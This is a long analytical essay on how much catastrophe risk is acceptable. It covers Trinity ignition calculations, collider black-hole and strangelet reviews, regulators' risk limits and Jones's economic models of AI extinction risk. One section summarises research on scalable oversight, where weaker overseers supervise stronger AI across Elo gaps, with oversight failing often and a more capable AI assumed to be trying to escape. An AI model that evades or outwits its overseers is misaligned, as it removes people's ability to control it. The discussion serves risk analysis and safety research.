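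Teller seems to have regarded the risk of igniting the atmosphere as a matter of degree. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting it, but that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. In a Web of Stories interview, a speaker who is apparently Teller says that measurements at Oak Ridge and calculations by Lowell Wood improved an "assurance of one in a million" to "one in many trillions". Neither remark proves that anyone worked out a probability before Trinity.

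Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, raised the same concern before the underwater bomb test of 1946. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics but wrote to Bethe that no human intellect has enough imagination to foresee what might happen far into new territory. He found any argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" exceedingly weak. Bethe discussed the question in a March 1946 article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020. He thought physicists could settle it with existing theory about well-explored phenomena, and he found no danger in air, water or any other natural substance. Five months later, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller reached nearly the same conclusion but complained about the lack of experimental foundations. The physics supported Bethe's conclusion, but no calculation could rule out the risks Bridgman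 was asking about, which were those nobody had thought to calculate.

### The collider reviews

Brookhaven built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider to smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. In 1999, a year before it started up, press reports that it might create a black hole alarmed the public, and the laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists, including Wit Busza, to investigate. The committee considered three dangers. The first was a black hole or similar gravitational effect, which they argued on theoretical grounds was very unlikely, without giving a number. The second was a change in the vacuum of space that would spread outwards and destroy everything. The third, to which they paid most attention, was the creation of strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet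 could attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter, growing until it consumed the Earth.

The committee thought theory was enough to rule this out, but it also had evidence from nature. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei at very high speeds, and since the Moon has no atmosphere, they have been hitting its surface directly for billions of years. If such collisions could create dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have been consumed long ago. The committee used the Moon's survival to derive an upper limit on the probability of a disaster at the collider, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion depending on the assumptions. The limit is uncertain partly because a strangelet formed on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up, while one made in the collider's head-on collisions could be almost at rest.

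At CERN, Arnon Dar and his colleagues avoided that problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. These collisions would sometimes leave behind slow strangelets, which would drift into stars and make them explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. Dar's team used this to calculate a limit of 2 in 100 million, which they called "a safe and stringent upper bound".

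Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, disagreed. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, he multiplied the CERN bound by a world population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths over the collider's ten-year life. He argued that nobody would allow the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public, for example through radiation. He proposed limiting the risk of extinction to 1 in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year, based on the limits regulators already applied to radiation hazards. The limit fell to 10⁻²² if future people counted and the population stayed at ten billion until the Sun consumed the Earth.

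Kent's comparison with 120 certain deaths treats an upper bound as if it were an estimate. The bound is the highest risk consistent with the astronomical evidence, and the true risk could be zero. Dar and his colleagues did not expect anyone to die, but they made a judgement about acceptable risk when they called their bound safe, and they did not explain why 120 expected deaths would be acceptable. Busza's committee seems to have accepted this criticism. In an early version of its report, the committee described its bounds as a comfortable margin, but in the final version it says that it does not attempt to "decide what is an acceptable upper limit".

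Our survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The Brookhaven report used the long history of cosmic-ray collisions to put the chance of a vacuum disaster below 2 in 10³⁶. AI Impacts is sceptical, because if one had ever happened in our part of the universe, nobody would be here to notice. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom proposed a way around this problem in *Nature* in 2005. If natural catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe reached them. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years.

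CERN faced similar questions about its much more powerful Large Hadron Collider, which started up in 2008. A black hole created by a cosmic ray would probably shoot straight through the Earth, but one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. These stars have survived for a very long time, so either cosmic rays do not make such black holes or the holes grow too slowly to matter.

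### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated risk of one in a billion means little if the calculation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument about the collider reviews in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

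Safety reports usually give only P(X | A), the risk of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this risk is one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the total risk, a thousand times the figure in the report. The flaw may be in the underlying theory, the model of the situation or the arithmetic.

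Ord's main evidence that excellent physicists make such errors is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The scientists at Los Alamos assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion. The lithium-7 contributed even more, and the bomb exploded with about 15 megatons instead of the predicted 5, spreading fallout over a much larger area than expected. The scientists had spent longer on that calculation than on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and by then they knew more about fusion. Ord concludes that people should have wanted the chance of a major error in the atmospheric calculation to be below 1%, and that Castle Bravo makes it hard to be that confident.

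The atmospheric calculation was less sensitive to error, however, than the one for Castle Bravo, which had to be accurate and was ruined by a neglected reaction. The scientists only needed to know whether fusion in the atmosphere could outpace the loss of heat, and they had deliberately exaggerated the fusion, so many errors would not have changed their conclusion. But they could still have missed a reaction, which is close to the danger that the 1946 report left open.

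Wartime secrecy made errors harder to catch. Ord notes that nobody outside the project reviewed the calculations, and that the scientists wanted the bomb to succeed. He suggests that a second team could have analysed the problem independently, and a "red team" could have looked for the strongest reasons to stop. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. This is why the collider physicists' use of both theory and astronomy is more reassuring than either would be alone.

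The weakness of the formula is P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, for which there is by definition no calculation. Someone who already considers strangelets extremely implausible can set it at one in a trillion, and the problem almost disappears. Still, the formula shows how demanding Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year is. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of catastrophe in that case would have to be below one in a trillion per year. People could justify such a number only by their general sense of how the world works. Taken literally, the limit may forbid any experiment that creates conditions unfamiliar in nature, including many that are safe.

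### The Compton constant

Tegmark returned to the subject in April 2025, when he and his MIT students Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni published *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a paper on whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. He used the term "Compton constant" for the probability that a race to build AI with general human-level abilities ends in humanity losing control of the Earth. His own estimate was above 90%, and he wanted AI companies to calculate the probability before going further, as the Manhattan Project had calculated the risk of the Trinity test.

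The paper treats oversight as a contest and rates both sides with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer is D points weaker than the system it supervises, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

A gap of 400 points gives the overseer about a 9% chance. General ability does not translate directly into skill at oversight or deception, so the researchers had language models play four games: the party game Mafia, a debate, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a wargame. They used the results to estimate how skill in each game rises with general ability.

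They then considered nested oversight, in which humans or a trusted AI supervise a slightly stronger AI, which supervises a stronger one in turn. Each added step narrows the gaps in ability but can itself fail. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage against systems of equal ability, and the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. Oversight then succeeds 50% of the time with one step, 58% with two and 52% with four. The researchers found that, with the best number of steps, oversight across a 400-point gap would succeed about 52% of the time in the debate game and only 9% to 14% in the other three games. Larger gaps reduced the success rate further.

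The 90% figure is Tegmark's own assessment, and it depends on assumptions beyond these results. At a gap of 400 points, the modeled failure rate is 48% in debate and roughly 86% to 91% in the other games. An overall rate above 90% assumes that the race will produce larger gaps, or that supervising a real superintelligence will resemble the wargame more than the debate. It also assumes that results from today's models hold for far more capable systems, that one failure is enough to lose control permanently, and that no other safeguard would catch it. The strongest assumption is that the more capable AI is trying to escape. If alignment worked, the AI's ability to outwit its overseer would not matter.

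The Compton constant is therefore an estimate of probability, like p(doom), but for loss of control instead of extinction, whereas Compton's three in a million was a limit on acceptable risk. If the estimate were above 90%, few people would need a limit to decide whether to proceed.

### How well the precedents fit AI

Several kinds of number appear in these cases, and people who cite them do not always keep them apart.

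| Source | Figure | What it measures | Expected deaths at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton, according to Buck | 3 in 1 million | Highest acceptable risk from the bomb | About 7,000 |
| Busza and co-authors | 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion | Upper bound on the collider's risk | 60,000 to 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues | 2 in 100 million | Upper bound on the collider's risk | 120 |
| Kent | 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or 10⁻²² counting future people | Highest acceptable risk | 0.000006 per year, for the first figure |
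| Tegmark | Above 90% | Estimated chance of losing control of AI | Not an estimate of deaths |

AI Impacts observes that every limit it found, including Aaronson's 2%, is below the median AI researcher's p(doom), usually by many orders of magnitude. But the physicists never faced a choice like the one about AI. In both cases their calculations convinced them that the danger was negligible, and they went ahead, so nobody had to give up something of great value because the risk was 1%, or even 1 in 10,000.

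They could also show that the risk was low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller exaggerated every uncertain quantity and still found that the fire would go out. No comparable calculation exists for AI. Researchers lack a theory that predicts what a more capable system will do, and pessimistic assumptions about its aims and abilities lead to a probability of extinction close to one. Applying Compton's limit of three in a million to AI today would mean forbidding advanced systems even if the true risk were zero, because nobody could prove that it was below the limit. Supporters of a near-zero limit may welcome that result and say that developers should produce the missing theory first.

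The recombinant DNA debate of the 1970s resembles this situation more closely. Biologists had begun combining the genes of different organisms and feared creating a deadly germ, but they had no way to calculate the risk. In 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg asked for a temporary halt to some experiments, without naming an acceptable probability of disaster, and scientists complied. Berg later recalled that the committee members thought there was little or no risk, but "nobody could say zero risk". A conference at Asilomar the following year let most of the research resume under strict guidelines and kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. The rules were relaxed as evidence of safety accumulated. It helped that most of the experiments were safe and that a short delay did little harm.

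The risk of igniting the atmosphere was also taken only once, at Trinity. If the first bomb did not ignite the air, another of the same size would not either. If each of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests since then had carried an independent risk of three in a million, the total risk would have been about 0.6%, but the risks were not independent, because they all depended on whether ignition was possible. A safe AI release provides less reassurance about the next one, because the next model may be able to do things its predecessor could not.

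The benefits of the collider and advanced AI differ even more than their risks. The collider offered knowledge about matter under extreme conditions, which would save few lives directly, so the break-even rule gives it a very low threshold. Advanced AI might cure diseases that kill millions of people each year, so someone who would refuse a one-in-a-million risk for the collider could consistently accept a much higher one for AI. This reasoning doesn't explain the contrast between Kent and Aaronson, since both considered risking the world for scientific knowledge. Their limits, 10⁻¹⁵ per year and a one-off 2%, differ by a factor of 20 trillion even over a single year. Aaronson was imagining far more important answers, but no plausible difference in the value of the knowledge could account for such a gap. He was much more willing than Kent to risk extinction for something else he valued.

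The atomic bomb had a stronger justification, since its builders feared that Germany would get one first. Ord points out that if ignition had been possible, a secret German bomb could have caused it too, so stopping the American project would have removed only part of the danger. The Germans may have been no more careful. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg never gave him a final answer on whether a nuclear chain reaction would stay under control. But Germany had surrendered by July 1945, so fear of a Nazi bomb could no longer justify even a small risk at Trinity.

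In 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, cited Trinity as a warning about competition with China. He said the Manhattan Project thought the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and tested it anyway, and he feared that rival countries would take similarly excessive risks with AI. He was wrong about what the physicists believed, since most had been satisfied for years that ignition would not happen. Their reasons came from the physics of nuclei and radiation and did not depend on whether Germany had a bomb programme. A company that builds AI at a p(doom) of 10% because its rivals will build it anyway has no comparable reasons to rule out catastrophe.

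## Limits regulators set on risks imposed on the public

Unlike the physicists at Los Alamos and CERN, who judged the dangers of their own work, regulators judge the dangers of other people's work. Chemical plants, reactors and airliners all carry a small risk of killing people, many of whom never agreed to it, and a regulator who tolerated no risk would have to ban them all. Several regulators have therefore published the highest risk they will tolerate.

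### The risk to one person

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). If an activity gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying per year, HSE regards the risk as unacceptable. Below 1 in a million per year, the risk is "broadly acceptable" and HSE usually requires no further precautions. Between those limits, the operator must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking any further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 per year. In June 2025 HSE wrote that it did not intend to change these principles.

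Few activities come near the upper limits. In 1999/2000 the risk of death at work was about 1 in 21,000 for a British construction worker. The average risk to the public from gas in the late 1990s was about 1 in 1.5 million per year.

Extinction would kill everyone, so a yearly probability of extinction is also each person's yearly risk of dying that way. Hubinger's estimate of roughly 1% a year is 100 times HSE's limit for the public and ten times its limit for workers. Even if others would build AI anyway, a company that adds only half a percentage point to the risk over ten years adds about 1 in 2,000 per year, five times the public limit. This comparison also doesn't account for everyone dying together.

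HSE's upper limit also differs from the break-even rule because it applies whatever the benefits. HSE rules out activities above the limit, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep them, on the principle that every individual has an unconditional right to some level of protection. It weighs costs against benefits only below the limit. HSE also believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. It does not list them, but if extinction is one, the acceptable probability is zero.

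### Reactors, aircraft and samples from Mars

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on numerical safety goals after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the commission adopted a trial objective in 1983 that a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. If 100 reactors only just met this objective, there would be about one core melt a century on average. The containment building around the reactor might protect most of the public from harm.

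The final policy of 1986 left out the figure for core melts, though the NRC's advisory committee continued to recommend it. Instead, for someone living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. A similar 0.1% limit covers cancer deaths among people within ten miles. The commission also proposed, for further study, that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be less than 1 in a million per reactor per year.

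Aviation regulators set risk limits per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines an "extremely improbable" failure, in *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), as one that nobody expects in the entire operating life of all aircraft of a given type. Engineers translate this into a probability of about 1 in a billion per flight hour for each failure that could destroy an aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this number came from an objective of reducing accidents caused by faults in aircraft systems from about four per 10 million flight hours to less than one. A large aircraft was assumed to have 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, so each was allowed a hundredth of the total. At one accident per 10 million flight hours, a passenger who flies 100 hours a year has about a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of being in such an accident.

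The rule for rock and soil brought back from Mars is the closest parallel to AI, because in both cases nobody knows whether the danger exists and the harm could be global. A guideline from the late 1990s required the chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle, 0.2 microns across or larger, to be below 1 in a million. The European Science Foundation (2012) reviewed the particle size and the required level of assurance. NASA's 2022 standard requires missions to show that they will avoid harmful contamination, and lets them tailor their case to the mission.

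The 1 in a million limit applies to the release of a Martian particle, which would probably do no harm because Mars may have no life and Martian organisms might not survive on Earth. If one released particle in a thousand caused a global catastrophe, the limit would keep the probability of catastrophe below 1 in a billion. One in a thousand is only an illustration, and no one can calculate the real figure.

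| Source | Event | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Per person per year |
| HSE | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | Per person per year |
| NRC, 1983 objective | Large-scale core melt | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor per year |
| NRC, 1986 guideline | Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1 million | Per reactor per year |
| International Federation of Airworthiness | One type of failure that could cause a fatal accident | 1 in 1 billion | Per flight hour |
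| European Science Foundation | Release of an unsterilised Martian particle | 1 in 1 million | Per mission |

### Voluntary and imposed risks

HSE's stricter limit for the public reflects the idea that people accept far larger risks when they choose them than when others impose them. A climber, for example, may accept a danger on a rock face that she would never accept from a factory next door. The American engineer Chauncey Starr made this idea famous in 1969. He reached his conclusion by comparing the deaths that various activities caused with their benefits. For electricity, he counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station. He assumed that the balance society had reached between risks and benefits showed what it found acceptable.

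The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein questioned this explanation in a 1980 study, which the blog post *Facts and Fears* (2009) summarises. Imposed risks are often also unfair or potentially catastrophic, and people may object mainly to those features.

The dispute over what people dislike about risks hardly matters for AI, because extinction would be imposed, unfair and catastrophic. On either account, regulators would have reason to put AI at the strict end of their range. A researcher at an AI company and a farmer who has never used AI face the same risk, but only the researcher is paid for creating it. Even if Coxon resigned from his job, he would still face the risk.

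### Extending a societal risk curve to extinction

A limit on each person's risk treats one accident that kills 1,000 people the same as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Regulators therefore also use societal risk curves, or F–N curves, which plot the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. The permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises.

HSE gives one point on such a curve. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its expected frequency at a single industrial site is above 1 in 5,000 per year. To extend this to other death tolls, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, advice for inspectors of chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn, assumes a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales. Ten times as many deaths then require a tenth of the frequency, so

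F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N.

The limit on annual probability is 0.01 divided by the number of deaths. That is 1 in 50,000 for 500 deaths, 1 in 100 million for a million deaths, and **1 in 800 billion** (about 1.25 × 10⁻¹²) for 8 billion deaths. Hubinger's 1% a year is 8 billion times higher than the limit for 8 billion deaths.

HSE would not endorse this result. It based its criterion on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged just tolerable after improvements and a debate in Parliament. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It is even less likely to suit extinction, which would kill 160 million times as many people as the 50-death accident it was written for. The limit also applies to only one site. If 1,000 sites each just met it, Britain would have an accident with at least 50 deaths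 every five years on average. AI is so broad a technology that it should arguably be compared with a whole industry, which would raise the limit, but the limit would still be far below 1% a year.

The result also depends heavily on the slope. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed giving slightly more weight to accidents with many early deaths, using a coefficient of 1.2. A slope of −1.2 would lower the limit for extinction to about 1 in 35 trillion per year, and a slope of −2 would lower it to about 1 in 10²⁰. According to HSE's guidance for inspectors, researchers have questioned such extra weighting, and even the slope of −1 is not authoritative for an event as large as extinction.

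Like Kent's limit for colliders, a limit of 1 in 800 billion is too strict for any safety argument to show that it has been met. It is also thousands of times lower than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, which Koch puts at about 1 in 100 million in a column on AI. The curve still shows that regulators who require large accidents to be rarer than small ones cannot consistently apply the ordinary limit of 1 in 10,000 to the death of everyone.

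### Russell's comparison with nuclear plants

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reaches a less extreme limit by starting from nuclear power. He is quoted in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) as reasoning that if 1 in 10 million per year is acceptable for a meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". (Koch's paraphrase puts the accepted risk of a meltdown at 1 in a million, but the other figure comes from Russell's own words.)

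His multiple corresponds to an extinction risk of about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. If the 10% risk falls within one decade, as Hubinger fears, AI is 1 million to 10 million times riskier than Russell's standard allows.

Russell starts from a meltdown probability of 1 in 10 million per year, which is a thousand times lower than the NRC's 1983 objective for core melts and ten times lower than its 1986 guideline for large releases. Starting from the 1983 figure instead, and setting the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times lower as Russell does, gives a limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year. A yearly extinction risk of 1% would still be 1,000 to 10,000 times too high.

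The factor of 10 to 100 is harder to defend. A meltdown might kill nobody or thousands, while extinction would kill billions, so a societal risk curve would require a much larger reduction. Russell's limit is 800 to 8,000 times more permissive than the extended HSE line. HSE cautions that its limits for nuclear risks do not apply unchanged to other industries, because some hazards are "more readily acceptable" than others, so the appropriate limit could be looser or stricter for AI.

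Russell's proposal to put the burden of proof on developers matters more than his exact numbers. Koch reports that Russell wants developers to demonstrate, before they release a product, that the risk of losing control is below a strict threshold. At an AI summit, Russell told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". A company could then not release a system merely because nobody had proved it dangerous. But developers and regulators would need a way of estimating the risk that both trusted.

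### Limits for AI models

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) tried to get round that problem in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which drew on limits for hazardous cargo, ships, air traffic and rocket launches. They compared limits on the risk of any serious harm with limits on a model's capabilities. A risk limit might set the highest acceptable probability that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. A capability limit describes what a model must not be able to do without further safeguards, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Risk limits express more directly what people care about, but capability limits are easier to test. They advised companies to use risk limits to help set capability limits, and then rely mainly on the capability limits when making decisions.

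The European Union put much of this approach into its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers models that pose "systemic risk", which includes loss of control and help with weapons. Under Commitment 4, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, companies that sign promise to specify criteria for acceptable systemic risk, determine whether a model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to proceed with developing, selling or using it.

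The code lets companies decide what level of risk is acceptable. CSET explains that they must define measurable tiers in advance, based on a model's capabilities, which makes it harder to relax the limit when a launch is due. Companies are supposed to release a model only when all its systemic risks are at acceptable levels. Two companies could therefore follow the same procedure with very different limits, as they already can under their own safety policies. Under HSE's bands, by contrast, the regulator sets the highest tolerable risk and the operator shows that the plant stays below it.

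### Whether the comparison is fair

Some risks were regulated before anyone could calculate them, which weakens the objection that these limits don't suit AI because regulators developed them for machines with known failure rates. That objection is truer of aircraft than of early reactors. According to the NRC's history, nobody had a method for calculating the accident risk of light-water reactors, the standard American type, until 1975. Regulators had already been licensing reactors for years, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions about accidents and requiring several layers of protection. HSE is also stricter when evidence is missing, and may, for example, treat a suspected carcinogen as though exposure will cause cancer.

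In rare cases, HSE considers a ban because it cannot find a control measure it trusts to work. Britain banned the manufacture and use of the carcinogen 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because exposure was so hard to control. Hubinger describes a similar situation when he admits that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But the ban on 2-naphthylamine was easier to justify because industry could use other chemicals. Whether less capable AI could similarly replace superintelligence depends on which benefits people want.

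The size of those benefits is a better objection. HSE says that people usually tolerate industrial risks in return for jobs, cheaper production, convenience or services such as electricity. Curing most diseases would be a much larger benefit than any of these. HSE also notes that electricity kills people every year but saves many more. It puts the average person's risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100 per year. If AI halved that, each person's risk would fall by half a percentage point a year. This would not make up for a 1% risk of extinction every year, but within a few years it would outweigh a one-off 1% risk. A fixed limit on the risk AI adds, with no allowance for the risk it removes, could therefore lead to more deaths.

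Governments have also run much larger risks with nuclear weapons than regulators allow in industry. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If such a war had only a 1% chance of ending humanity, the crisis carried at least a 1 in 300 risk of extinction. HSE acknowledges that people may tolerate different risks in war than in peace, and supporters of rapid AI development could argue that competition with a hostile state justifies similar risks.

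But taking a risk does not show that it was justified. Starr's method has the same weakness, since it treats whatever balance of risk and benefit society has reached as acceptable, even if people were badly informed or had no say. Kennedy himself thought peace at least as likely as war, so the peaceful outcome of the crisis is little evidence that the risk was worth taking. The two governments did not treat the danger as acceptable afterwards, and in 1963 they set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

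Both sides kept their weapons largely because each feared being the only one to disarm. Deterrence is therefore a precedent for taking a risk because a rival does, and is weak evidence of how much risk either side would have accepted if both could safely have given up the weapons. Those weapons also already existed, whereas nobody has built superintelligence yet, so governments could still refuse it without dismantling anything, although they would give up or delay its benefits. HSE similarly is stricter about new housing near a chemical plant than about existing homes there, because refusing permission costs relatively little compared with making an existing site safer.

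## Economic models that trade growth against extinction

HSE's upper limits apply whatever the benefits, whereas economists usually let the benefits determine the limit. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asked what risk of extinction from advanced AI a planner would accept in return for much faster economic growth, if the planner wanted to maximise everyone's total wellbeing.

The break-even rule does not specify how much better AI would make the future. Jones estimates this from data on how people trade money against their own safety and an assumption about how much additional wealth improves wellbeing. His results depend heavily on that assumption, and he told SIEPR that they were neither predictions nor recommendations.

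### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, society can run an AI for as many years as it likes. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, but there is also a yearly hazard d of extinction. After T years consumption has grown from c0 to c = c0 × exp(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is exp(−dT). Let u(c) be a person's yearly wellbeing, or utility, at consumption c, with death counting as zero. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that consumption stays at c forever afterwards. The planner then chooses T to maximise

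exp(−dT) × u(c0 × exp(gT)).

The size of the population and the planner's discount rate make no difference, because they multiply the gains and the losses equally.

Running the AI for one more year puts u(c) at risk with probability d, an expected loss of d × u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c. Each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c), the marginal utility, so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The gain and the loss are equal when

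**u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/d.**

Jones calls the left side v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. If v is 6, people value an extra year of life as much as six years of consumption. In the cases Jones considers, v rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose by dying and get less out of additional goods. The planner therefore runs the AI until v(c) reaches g/d and then switches it off. If v is already above g/d today, the planner never switches it on.

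### The value of a year of life

Jones calculates today's v from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, or accept for small increases. If 100,000 workers each accept an extra $100 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they receive $10 million for one expected death. US government agencies use roughly that figure to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, so $10 million for a life comes to $250,000 per year of life. Dividing that by annual consumption per person in the United States, which Jones puts at about $40,000, gives a v of about 6.

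Jones assumes that AI would raise growth to 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate. With v at 6, the planner switches the AI on only if the hazard is below 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones tries hazards of 1% and 2%. He says both numbers are made up, although the first happens to match Hubinger's 1% a year.

He also needs to know how fast v rises with consumption. For this he uses a standard family of utility functions,

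u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

with ū + ln c in the special case of γ = 1, which economists call log utility. The number γ is the curvature. It measures how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if it is 2 and an eighth if it is 3. Jones sets the constant ū so that v is 6 today. If today's consumption counts as 1, utility today is also 6 in every case, and a hazard of 1% a year gives these results:

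| Curvature | Utility | Highest possible utility | Years of AI | Final consumption | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 6 + ln c | No limit | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 7 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.5 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With log utility, the planner runs the AI until ln c has risen by 4, which raises v from 6 to 10. People who survive are then 55 times richer, whereas American incomes have grown only about 18-fold since 1870. Running the AI for that long carries a one-in-three chance that everyone dies.

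If the hazard is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/d falls to 5. That is below today's v of 6, so the planner never runs the AI at any of the three curvatures. Part of the drop from 40 years to none depends on the exact value of v. In a later paper, Jones puts American consumption per person at $56,000, which would lower v to about 4.5. With log utility and a 2% hazard, the planner would then run the AI for five years and accept a 9.5% risk of extinction.

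### Why a ceiling on wellbeing matters

The three utility functions are almost identical near today's level of consumption but differ greatly far above it. With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, about 0.7, however rich people already are. At a curvature of 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. Utility is therefore bounded, which means it approaches a limit, here 7, but never reaches it. People already have 6 of a possible 7, so unlimited wealth could make their lives at most a sixth better.

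With log utility, the 40-year run raises utility from 6 to 10, and the expected value is still about 6.7 after accounting for the one-in-three chance of death. At a curvature of 2, the same 55-fold increase in consumption raises utility only to 6.98. The expected value is then about 4.7, far below the 6 from leaving the AI switched off. A planner with this utility function stops after four and a half years because most of the remaining growth would add very little utility.

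Utility may not have a fixed ceiling. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a commentary that shares its title with Jones's paper, reports an objection from Philip Trammell. Someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics or a telephone, so new products may raise the ceiling. If so, AI that invented such products would be worth more than Jones's utility functions allow.

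### A single gamble

In Jones's second model, a planner decides once whether to adopt AI, which may kill everyone immediately. If humanity survives, consumption grows faster forever. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. The planner adds up the discounted utility of everyone alive in each future year. By the break-even rule, the highest acceptable probability of extinction is 1 − V0/V1, where V0 is this total without AI and V1 is the total with AI if humanity survives.

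Jones considers 10% growth and a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. For each, he calculates one cutoff with mortality unchanged and another with mortality halved from 1% to 0.5% a year.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
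| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

These figures come from the working paper, and those in the journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), may differ slightly. Jones summarised the journal article in an October 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, and said that the cutoff falls to "2% or less" at a curvature of 2 or 3. That fits the working paper's 1.9% but not its 4.9%.

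The 7.1% cutoff for infinite consumption follows from a short calculation. In this model each future year counts 2% less than the one before, half because people die and half because the planner is impatient, after allowing for births. A constant amount received every year is worth that amount divided by 0.02. With infinite consumption, utility is 7 forever, which is worth 7/0.02 = 350. Without AI, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. The gap of 1/c starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% a year as consumption grows, and discounting reduces its value by another 2% a year, so the gap is worth 1/0.04 = 25 in total. The future without AI is worth 350 − 25 = 325, and the cutoff is 25/350, or 7.1%.

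The same answer comes from multiplying 1/7 by 1/2. People today are one-seventh below the ceiling, so they would accept at most a 1/7 risk if they otherwise stayed at today's level forever. But after discounting, ordinary growth would close half of the gap without AI, which halves the risk they would accept.

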